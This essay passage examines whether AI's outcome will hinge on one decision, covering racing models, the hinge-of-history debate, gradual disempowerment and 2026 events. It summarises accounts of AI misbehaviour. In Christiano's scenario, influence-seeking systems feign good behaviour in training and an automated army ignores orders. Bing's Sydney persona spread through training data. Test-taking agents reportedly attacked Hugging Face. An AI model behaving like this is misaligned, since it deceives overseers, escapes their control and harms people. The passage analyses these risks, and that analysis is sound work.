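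### More than one gambler

Jones and Bostrom mostly write as if one society could decide. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead modelled several teams that each choose how much safety to give up for speed.

In a simple race of this kind, two teams each have a level of skill between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Each chooses a safety level, where 0 means certain disaster if it wins and 1 means no danger, and the team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins. Suppose each team knows the other's skill and thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader's skill is 0.7 and its rival's is 0.4, the leader can't set its safety level above 0.3 without letting the rival overtake it by taking fewer precautions. It therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

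The gap between the two teams averages one third across all possible levels of skill, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. With five teams, the gap between the best two averages one sixth, and the average chance of disaster rises to five sixths. If every team took full precautions, the most skilled one would still win and nobody would die, but if only the leader took them, it would lose the race.

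Whether competitors can do better depends partly on what they can see of one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing. Once the danger is high enough, each wants to stop only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until disaster. In one version of the model, the same happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop, even when both would rather stop.

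An agreement to stop might also get harder to keep. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than 6 after two years. The latest workable date for reviewing the agreement is about 19 months after it begins, so the rivals would have to decide again by then.

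## How likely is it that we live at the decisive moment in history?

If a decision about AI in the next few years will settle humanity's future, then we live at the most important time in history. Philosophers call the claim that we live at such a time the hinge of history hypothesis. They disagree about how unlikely it is before considering the arguments for it, and about whether those arguments are strong enough to outweigh that initial improbability.

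The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave this idea its name when he wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) collects his brief remarks on the subject. Parfit thought science would soon give people even greater power to change themselves and their successors. He believed that if they acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would get through its most dangerous period and could spread across the galaxy.

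The astronomer Carl Sagan described something similar in 1994. He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and suddenly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. The danger might end because people become wise enough to handle their technology, or because they live on so many planets that no single disaster can kill them all.

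The other argument for the hypothesis is lock-in by the first superintelligence, which MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He credits Carl Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal time comes when people learn to engineer the values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetics or advanced brainwashing.

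### A low starting probability

MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them. He chose this definition to help people decide when to give. At a real return of 5 percent, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold, so anyone who cares about the distant future has a strong reason to save unless the present offers exceptional opportunities.

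Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal moment and still had very little influence.

MacAskill argues that, before looking at any evidence, you should treat yourself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest. By the same reasoning, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million.

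The same reasoning works for periods of time. Suppose history will have 10,000 periods, one of which is the most influential. Before considering any evidence, the chance that it is ours is 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence multiplies these odds by how many times more likely we would be to see it if ours were the most influential period than if it were not.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Chance that ours is the most influential period |
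|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

A clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for significance raises the odds of a hypothesis by a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubted that the case for our living at the hinge of history was much stronger evidence than one good trial. The arguments were informal and about future events, and few outsiders had tried to find fault with them.

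In his 2019 essay he reached a factor of 100 another way, by asking how often people in ordinary times would have had impressive evidence that they were living at the hinge. He guessed that people had such evidence in at least one of the past hundred centuries, with the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars as candidates. If such evidence is certain to appear at the real hinge and appears in 1 percent of other centuries, it is 100 times more likely at the hinge.

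People do sometimes mistake their own time for the decisive moment in history, or make a similar mistake. Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, urged him to crush the feudal lords at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The advice was reasonable, since the unification that followed shaped China for two thousand years, but few people now would call it the decisive moment in all of history.

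MacAskill thinks the conclusion is suspicious as well as improbable. If somebody deals you a pack of cards in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if your reasoning tells you that you live at the most important time ever, it's more likely that you made a mistake than that you happen to live then. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable". He also thought that even 0.1 percent might justify a lot of work on preventing extinction, because so much would be at stake.

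### Whether early centuries should start with better odds

In the comments on MacAskill's essay, Toby Ord agreed that the evidence probably couldn't overcome such a low starting probability, but he thought that probability was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early one rules out any later one. If such an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in each century that humanity reaches, it has a 10 percent chance of coming in the first century, 9 percent in the second and about 4 percent in the tenth.

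Nobody knows the real chance that the decisive moment falls in a given century. Ord suggested estimating it with a rule from the mathematician Laplace, which gives an event that hasn't happened in *n* periods a 1 in (*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the next one is 1 in 2,002. But Ord would rather count lives than years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the next century is more like a twentieth of human history. This gives a starting chance of about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent with a variant of the rule that he prefers. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the century is decisive as if it isn't would raise even the lower figure to 72 percent.

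MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results in other cases. The first person ever to live would have to be 50 percent confident of being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were to follow. The rule's result also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first farms or the first computers. Ord said he would use the rule only where one event rules out later ones, whereas the birth of one strong person doesn't prevent others from being born later.

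He also reversed the argument. If humanity died out next century, nobody would be surprised if this century or the next had been the most influential. So a starting chance of one in a million for any given century nearly rules out extinction next century, which is a strong conclusion to reach without examining any evidence about weapons or viruses. I. J. Good's generation could have used the same reasoning to dismiss the hydrogen bomb.

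MacAskill's best response is that he and Ord were discussing different claims. A lock-in that nobody could affect would be momentous, but the century in which it happened would have no special influence. Ord's rule also fits the past poorly, because someone applying it from the beginning would have given humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without the event. Ord admitted that this "reflects poorly" on his starting point. MacAskill suggested that 2,000 centuries without the event should make us think the chance per century is very low.

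Neither starting point is clearly right, but the choice between them changes the answer from 1 percent to 72 percent on the same evidence.

### What happens if the future may be short

MacAskill's hypothesis is that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) points out that this assumes humanity survives. If we knew the hypothesis was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, whereas Parfit called our time the hinge of history because our survival was in doubt.

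The low starting probability depends on this assumption. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that 9,999 more follow. On average about 9,000 centuries remain, counting this one, so one might think the chance that ours is the most influential of them is 1 in 9,000. But if this century is the last, it is certain to be the most influential one left. The chance is therefore

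0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 10 percent.

Nearly all of that 10 percent comes from the case where humanity dies out. If the future is long, our chance of being at its most influential point is still 1 in 10,000. Mogensen's correction therefore supports Parfit's view that we might fail more than it supports the view that we will make a choice that shapes the next million years. Even if the future is short, the century is a hinge in any useful sense only if somebody could have prevented the extinction.

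Mogensen also criticises MacAskill's other main argument, which doesn't rely on starting probabilities. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, thought slavery was natural and had no idea how long humanity might last. MacAskill argues that this person would have done better to save money for us than to try to improve the distant future directly. Our descendants will probably know much more than we do, so he concludes that we should expect them to be more influential than we are, and save for them.

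Mogensen finds it odd that influence should grow over time, since earlier people shape later ones and not the reverse. MacAskill avoids this problem by counting some ways of shaping later people, such as recruiting more altruists, as investment. But he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending, and it isn't clear how he distinguishes the two. Growing influence may also be irrelevant to the choice between spending and saving. If both have become more effective at the same rate, spending's increased effectiveness is no reason to save.

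A simpler problem with leaving decisions about AI to wiser descendants is that lock-in would prevent them from making those decisions.

### Growth that cannot last

MacAskill thinks the best argument that we live at the decisive moment in history is that economic growth is unusually fast and can't continue for long. The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year. If it grew by only 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief episode in any long history. People also invent things fastest during that episode, so they are more likely to discover a technology that decides the future.

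This greatly reduces the number of centuries to consider. Suppose the decisive moment has a 10 percent chance of falling in the period of fast growth, and that this period lasts 100 centuries. If each of those centuries is equally likely to contain it, ours has a 0.1 percent chance, ten times the original 1 in 10,000. Separate evidence that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise this to 9 percent. If fast growth lasts only five centuries, each starts at 2 percent, and the same evidence raises ours to 67 percent.

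MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual, but replies that the argument applies just as well to other centuries in the next few thousand years. Fast change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out, which reduces the influence of people who care about the distant future.

He gives a similar answer to the argument that humanity is unusually vulnerable, and unusually easy to influence, while it lives on one planet. That could remain true for thousands of years. Moving to a second planet would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow them there.

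### How much survival is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) asks how much people would gain by getting through this century. The paper starts with a simple model in which every century of human life is equally valuable and brings the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the future is worth only about four centuries of life on average. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is then worth a tenth of a century of life. Cutting it from 2 to 1.8 percent is worth the same, because the smaller reduction protects a longer future.

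A high risk doesn't by itself make surviving this century enormously valuable. People who survive a dangerous century only to face another just like it haven't gained much. Survival is that valuable only if the danger ends soon, as Sagan hoped. The table gives the value of the same cut in risk, from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
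|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but say little about how. Thorstad considers whether greater unity might reduce the risk. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. That might make it take extinction more seriously, but the risk has to fall by a factor of 200 to get from 20 percent to 0.1 percent.

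Another hope, based on a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that societies will spend more on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction blame new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it.

Settling other planets would mainly help against natural disasters. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total risk of 1 in 6.

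Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that manages every other risk. This possibility matters most to people who think AI makes the present decisive. If a superintelligence brought the risk down to 0.01 percent by the end of this century, the same cut from 20 to 18 percent would be worth about 200 centuries under his formula. His paper therefore doesn't refute them, but it does show that they have to assume a superintelligence would remove nearly all other dangers and keep doing so for a very long time. Surviving its arrival isn't enough if rival systems then threaten everyone for the next thousand years.

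Something important may be decided now even if the payoff is low. A century with a 20 percent risk of extinction might well be humanity's last, even if those who survived it could expect only a few more centuries.

### MacAskill's change of mind

In a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said he had become much more sympathetic to the view he once doubted. In his informal comparison, people who reason from how a particular process works had done better on Covid, solar power and AI than people who forecast from long-run patterns. He also thought there was much better evidence about AI than a few years before. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years. He acknowledged that superforecasters mostly didn't share his views.

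A good record on Covid and solar power is a reason to trust this kind of reasoning more, but it doesn't meet the standard MacAskill set himself earlier. To raise the probability that we live at the hinge from 1 in 10,000 to 10 percent, the reasoning would have to misidentify fewer than about one ordinary century in 1,100 as the hinge. A few informally recorded successful forecasts can't establish that. The growth of investment is more persuasive because, like the argument from economic growth, it reduces the number of periods that could be the hinge.

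In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade, while human thought and government procedures stay as slow as they were. In this scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

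If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the case for an unusually pivotal decade is much stronger than the one MacAskill rejected in 2020. But his old reservation about fast change also becomes stronger. He counts a time as influential only if people can use their opportunities well, and a president with 20 minutes to decide may not be able to. This is partly why they want governments to prepare now, for instance by spreading data centres across several democracies and making it easier for officials to use AI advice.

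### An influential century without a decisive choice

MacAskill came to believe that we live at something like the hinge of history, but not that a single decision will settle the outcome. He and Moorhouse expect a rapid succession of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, the rights of digital minds, who owns resources in space, and how to stop whoever controls superintelligence from seizing power. They reject the idea that everything depends on whether developers solve alignment. An aligned superintelligence could help with some of these decisions, but others would come up before it existed.

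The belief that this is the most influential century and the belief that one choice will largely determine the outcome need separate evidence. Suppose someone is 50 percent confident in the first and thinks that, if it is true, the second has a 20 percent chance of being true. That person should be only 10 percent confident that both are true, and would still have to work out which choice it was.

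In his 2019 essay, MacAskill lists some past periods that may have been especially influential. One is the Axial Age, when the traditions behind several of today's major religions took shape. It lasted for centuries and involved many teachers, converts and rulers, and nobody can point to one decision that settled the outcome. The making of the American constitution comes closer to a single decisive choice. John Adams thought that institutions which "set out wrong" could return to the right path only by accident. But the delegates in Philadelphia needed the states to approve their work, and later generations amended it.

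A single decisive choice might even make the century less influential for most people, because MacAskill measures influence by how much good someone could do with extra resources. If one committee's vote settled everything, money and effort would matter only if they could change that vote, and almost nobody could reach the committee. Far more people would have a chance to affect the outcome if it depended on hundreds of decisions in parliaments, companies and laboratories.

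## Could the outcome be settled gradually, with no decisive moment?

People might lose control of the future over decades, through millions of ordinary choices about whom to hire, what to buy and whose advice to follow. The outcome could still be extreme, and people could still affect it, but no single decision would largely determine it. Most stories about the singularity instead have a decisive event, such as a committee voting, a company launching a system or a machine taking over.

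### A slow failure and a sudden one

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. He instead described a slow failure and a sudden one that could grow out of it.

The slow failure happens because trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, and much less well for what they actually want, such as less crime. An automated police force trained to reduce reported crime might get better at discouraging complaints and hiding its mistakes than at catching burglars. Companies would learn to raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would grow richer on paper while their advisers misled them about how their money was being used.

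At first people would notice problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to become harder as the systems grow more complicated, until people need AI to repair AI and must judge the repairs by something else that is easy to measure. Many people really would be getting richer, so intelligent people would disagree about whether anything was wrong. There might never be a "discrete point" at which most of them agreed that something was.

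The sudden failure starts with AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training, because that is a way to gain influence. If people then gave more responsibility to the systems that seemed well behaved, they would be rewarding the appearance of good behaviour. Some systems would fail badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. But if people were good at catching small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one, and so might not agree to expensive precautions.

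Eventually people would depend on these systems so heavily that they couldn't recover if many failed together. After that, a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures. The failures could also begin quietly, if a general gave an order one day and the automated army ignored it. In either case, people would have lost the ability to recover before they found out.

Christiano added that if progress were fast enough, the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across society. His alarm in 2026 about a disaster within months is therefore consistent with his earlier view of the causes.

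### Institutions that stop needing people

In Christiano's sudden failure, some machines seek influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control even if no machine sought it. They say economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work, taxes and cooperation. Because of this need, the people in charge have to keep everyone else reasonably healthy, educated and content. Every society so far has had this need, so it is easy to overlook.

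For over a century, about 60 percent of American output has gone to pay for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. People can buy things because someone pays them for useful work. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps its staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Fewer people will train for jobs they expect machines to take, which will make the machines more necessary. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state payments, but they would have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, automated businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and they would struggle to afford necessities even as the economy boomed.

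Culture has depended on people too. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. A mild early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney entered the training data of later models. People could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of prompting.

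Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a country that needs skilled workers has to pay for schools. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to do the work of officials and police would need very little from its citizens. It might also be able to break up protests before they started.

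These institutions may not be able to correct one another, because each is losing its own reasons to serve people. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them for money. If the government also regulates AI to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they believe. Giving citizens more power over the government would help only if AI hadn't already shaped what they wanted. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising.

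Aligning each AI system with its user wouldn't solve this. A manager who asks an AI to cut costs, and gets lower costs, has no reason to complain. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They also quote Andrew Critch, who proposed pivotal processes, as estimating a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result.

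The least certain part of the argument is how quickly institutions would stop serving people they no longer needed. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions are older than its oil industry. Rules that people make before the money arrives may last. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so nobody knows how it would treat them if it didn't.

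### Many lesser harms and one shock

Toby Ord wrote that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts such decisive catastrophes with accumulative ones, in which many lesser harms wear down a society's resilience over years until a shock causes a collapse it can't reverse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made it hard for people to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automated trading has made markets unstable, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot, trusting one another too little to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

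A simple model shows why the attack isn't the decisive event. Suppose one serious shock hits a society every year, equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, and the society collapses if the shock exceeds its resilience. Resilience starts at 100, and lesser harms remove 2 points before each shock. The chance of collapse rises from 2 percent in the first year to 4 percent in the second and 20 percent in the tenth, and the chance of surviving all ten years is about 31 percent.

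If the collapse comes in the tenth year, preventing that year's shock would have given the society nearly four more years on average. If people had stopped the lesser harms after the first year, the risk would have stayed at 2 percent a year and the society could have expected to last about fifty years. Someone who prevented the attack of 2040 would have been a hero, but would probably have had to prevent another such shock quite soon.

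An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing how quickly Covid spread worldwide. This explains how a collapse could be global, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world did recover from Covid. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an argument for extinction has to show both how the harm would spread and why adaptation and recovery would fail. Kasirzadeh explains the spread much more fully than the failure to recover.

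Her distinction still matters for policy. To prevent sudden catastrophes, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulating harms, she wants many separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### What if people fight back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks these accounts make people far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes many ways in which one problem makes another worse, but very little to counteract them. In both accounts, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition.

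Past technologies did meet opposition. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. De Garis expected a similar division, but over whether to build godlike machines. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in America, Europe and China because their laws and institutions differ, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another.

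Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but his examples don't show that they would succeed. The textile workers lost, and their industry kept its machines. The accounts he criticises also include some discussion of resistance. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but thought most would be misdirected because the problem would be so hard to understand. He also expected states that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that the countries whose people had the least power could end up with the strongest economies.

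Jedlička accepts much of this, including that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades and that humanity could still lose control permanently. He also thinks events might unfold as the gradual accounts describe for years before a revolution interrupted them. Resistance therefore makes a smooth decline unlikely, but a violent one could still end in permanent loss of control.

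### Predictions that change what happens

Jedlička proposes distinguishing a technological singularity, which is a threshold in what machines can do, from a social singularity, which is a break in society that people cause by expecting the technological one. The social response has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop or govern AI, so protests or delays alone don't qualify. Such a break might come years before superintelligence, or prevent anyone from ever building it.

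The idea builds on the self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Companies and governments that believe somebody will soon build superintelligence may likewise race to build it first. But the same belief could lead frightened voters to demand a ban that makes the prediction false.

Suppose that superintelligence would have a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years if nobody expected it, and that fear lowers this chance by 8 percentage points for every 10 points of probability people assign to it. If a forecaster announces 60 percent and everyone believes it, the chance falls to 12 percent. Only a forecast of 33 percent would still be right after everyone believed it.

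Suppose instead that belief encourages racing, so that the chance starts at 10 percent and rises by 8 points for every 10 points of belief. If people believe a forecast of 10 percent, the chance rises to 18 percent. The only forecast that is still correct once people believe it is 50 percent. Both effects are probably present already, and nobody knows how strong either is.

This makes forecasts about AI hard to judge, even afterwards. If no catastrophe happens, people who predicted one can say that their warning worked, and sometimes they will be right. People still argue about whether this happened with the Y2K bug.

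A social singularity would bring back a dramatic turning point, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to decide the outcome. Jedlička notes that revolutions often surprise even their participants. A campaigner might hope for a sudden change in public opinion about AI but couldn't schedule one or be sure which side would benefit.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject both the utopian and the catastrophic picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They object that both treat AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades. They think people can remain in control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

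Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, some people begin to use them, and organisations gradually change how they work to get the benefit. Each step has its own speed limit, so an impressive new model may have little effect for years. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, they summarise one from May 2025 as claiming that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they're right, there is no particular moment at which a decision about superintelligence must be made.

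The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has a committee's vote decide the outcome, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The project expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that their judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is less obvious, because both sides expect AI to spread through ordinary business decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think this gives people time to build controls, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will punish companies that keep people in charge.

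Suppose it costs a company $2 to have a person check each decision its AI makes. If the AI gets one decision in a thousand wrong and each mistake costs the company $5,000, checking saves an average of $5 per decision, more than it costs. Once the AI gets only one in five thousand wrong, checking saves $1, and the company has a reason to stop. This is true even if some mistakes do far more damage to other people, unless the law makes the company pay for that damage. Better AI can therefore remove the financial reason for human control one company at a time. The future Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems to need laws or customs that keep people in charge when doing so is no longer profitable.

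### The joint statement and the events of 2026

In July 2025, several people from both camps spent a two-day workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised that they couldn't find any. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the workshop, lists eleven points on which they agree.

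Most of the agreement depends on what both sides call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that things won't be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys it within the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful in that case. Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another fifty years.

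They also agreed that, because nobody has solved alignment, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't let any of these systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Both sides want companies to tell the public about their safety measures and give independent auditors access. They also think governments should learn enough to notice if a company starts rapidly improving its AI in secret, which both sides think could be catastrophic.

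Events in 2026 supported some of the shared forecasts. The signatories thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and by the end of 2026 it had largely solved many benchmarks that were hard a year earlier. In July, agents that were supposed to be taking a test attacked Hugging Face, which supports the signatories' advice to treat every system as possibly misaligned.

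Two other forecasts have done badly. The signatories expected that AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods before strong AGI, and that in early 2029 it still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. In 2026, AI agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. People chose the problem, and mathematics needs no laboratory, but it's hard to say that these agents couldn't work by themselves for long.

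The agreement about dates has weakened too, because the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about the economy has held up better so far. Their index includes a June 2026 essay on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers. In remarks to a meeting of historians, published as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel said that people were taking up generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer recalls someone in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months, but California was still short of housing in 2026.

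A fairly ordinary economy in 2026 is little evidence for either camp, because both predicted one. *AI 2027* also forecast that companies would adopt AI gradually until strong AGI arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that people who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. An impressive model doesn't refute the view either, if the view is about how slowly people put models to use, and a single year's events will rarely refute a forecast that covers several decades.

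Progress in automating AI research is a better test, because the camps expect different things from it. Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data and other outside limits will hold back self-improving AI, but concede they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress counts against their view. In August 2026 they reported that agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research, but they called this early evidence, and it came from two case studies.

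In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many people, including the journalist Derek Thompson, find their view useful on the economy but unconvincing on safety. These readers have a point, because slow adoption protects people mainly from effects that depend on adoption. Someone who wants to use AI to attack a power station doesn't have to wait the ten years an office may need to reorganise around it.

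### Thresholds that nobody notices

People may gradually lose control of their institutions until they can't regain it, even if nothing dramatic ever happens. Suppose they begin with full control, lose 3 percentage points of it every year, and need at least 40 percent to win any back. They can still reverse the loss in year 20 but not in year 21, though life in the two years would feel almost the same. Each year's loss contributed equally, and avoiding one would have delayed the point of no return by only a year.

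This example has a threshold but no decisive choice. A historian might later call year 20 the last chance, but nobody could have known that at the time, because nobody knew the threshold was at 40 percent. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such tipping points as an open research question.

It may be easier to check whether people can still take decisions back from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only when the loss of human influence is permanent and no realistic means of restoring it remain. A hospital that lets AI make its diagnoses can return to human diagnosis while it still employs doctors who know how to diagnose. If it stops training doctors, it may still have the legal right to switch off the AI decades after it can no longer manage without it.

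Some decisions in a gradual process may also matter much more than others. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. An act of Parliament settled the gauge in Britain in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others in the United States. Once companies had laid thousands of miles of track, changing the gauge would have been extremely expensive. A law that let AI systems own property, or a decision to automate most of an army, might be similarly hard to undo. In a 2002 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Bostrom wrote that near-term choices might put humanity on a track that leads inevitably to a bad outcome, even if it took a long time to get there.

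The single-decision claim could be true of a gradual catastrophe if one early choice outweighed all the others. But there are many candidates for that choice, and Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any one would be enough. A country that banned AI from owning property would still face the same competitive pressure to automate its offices and army.

Gradual neglect can also create a decisive moment later. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in many separate defences against the misuse of AI, because a policy of keeping the technology out of dangerous hands depends on a single chokepoint. Without this investment, they warn, governments will eventually have to take extraordinary measures anyway, and these will be more burdensome and less effective.

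## What happened when a decision presented as the decisive one came due?

People announced decisive choices about technology long before AI companies existed. In 1946 the United States told the United Nations to choose between world peace and world destruction, but neither followed. In December 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist described a similarly momentous choice about AI. The events of 2026 show how companies and governments acted as that choice approached.

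### What counts as a critical juncture

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines a critical juncture, a term from political science, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. In ordinary times, laws, habits and economic interests leave leaders with few options. These constraints loosen during a juncture, then tighten again and keep in place whatever the leaders chose.

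The idea of a juncture is weaker than the single-decision claim. A juncture can last for years and include many decisions by several people, if it is short compared with the process it starts. It also applies only to a particular institution, since a crisis that transforms a country's political parties may leave its courts unchanged.

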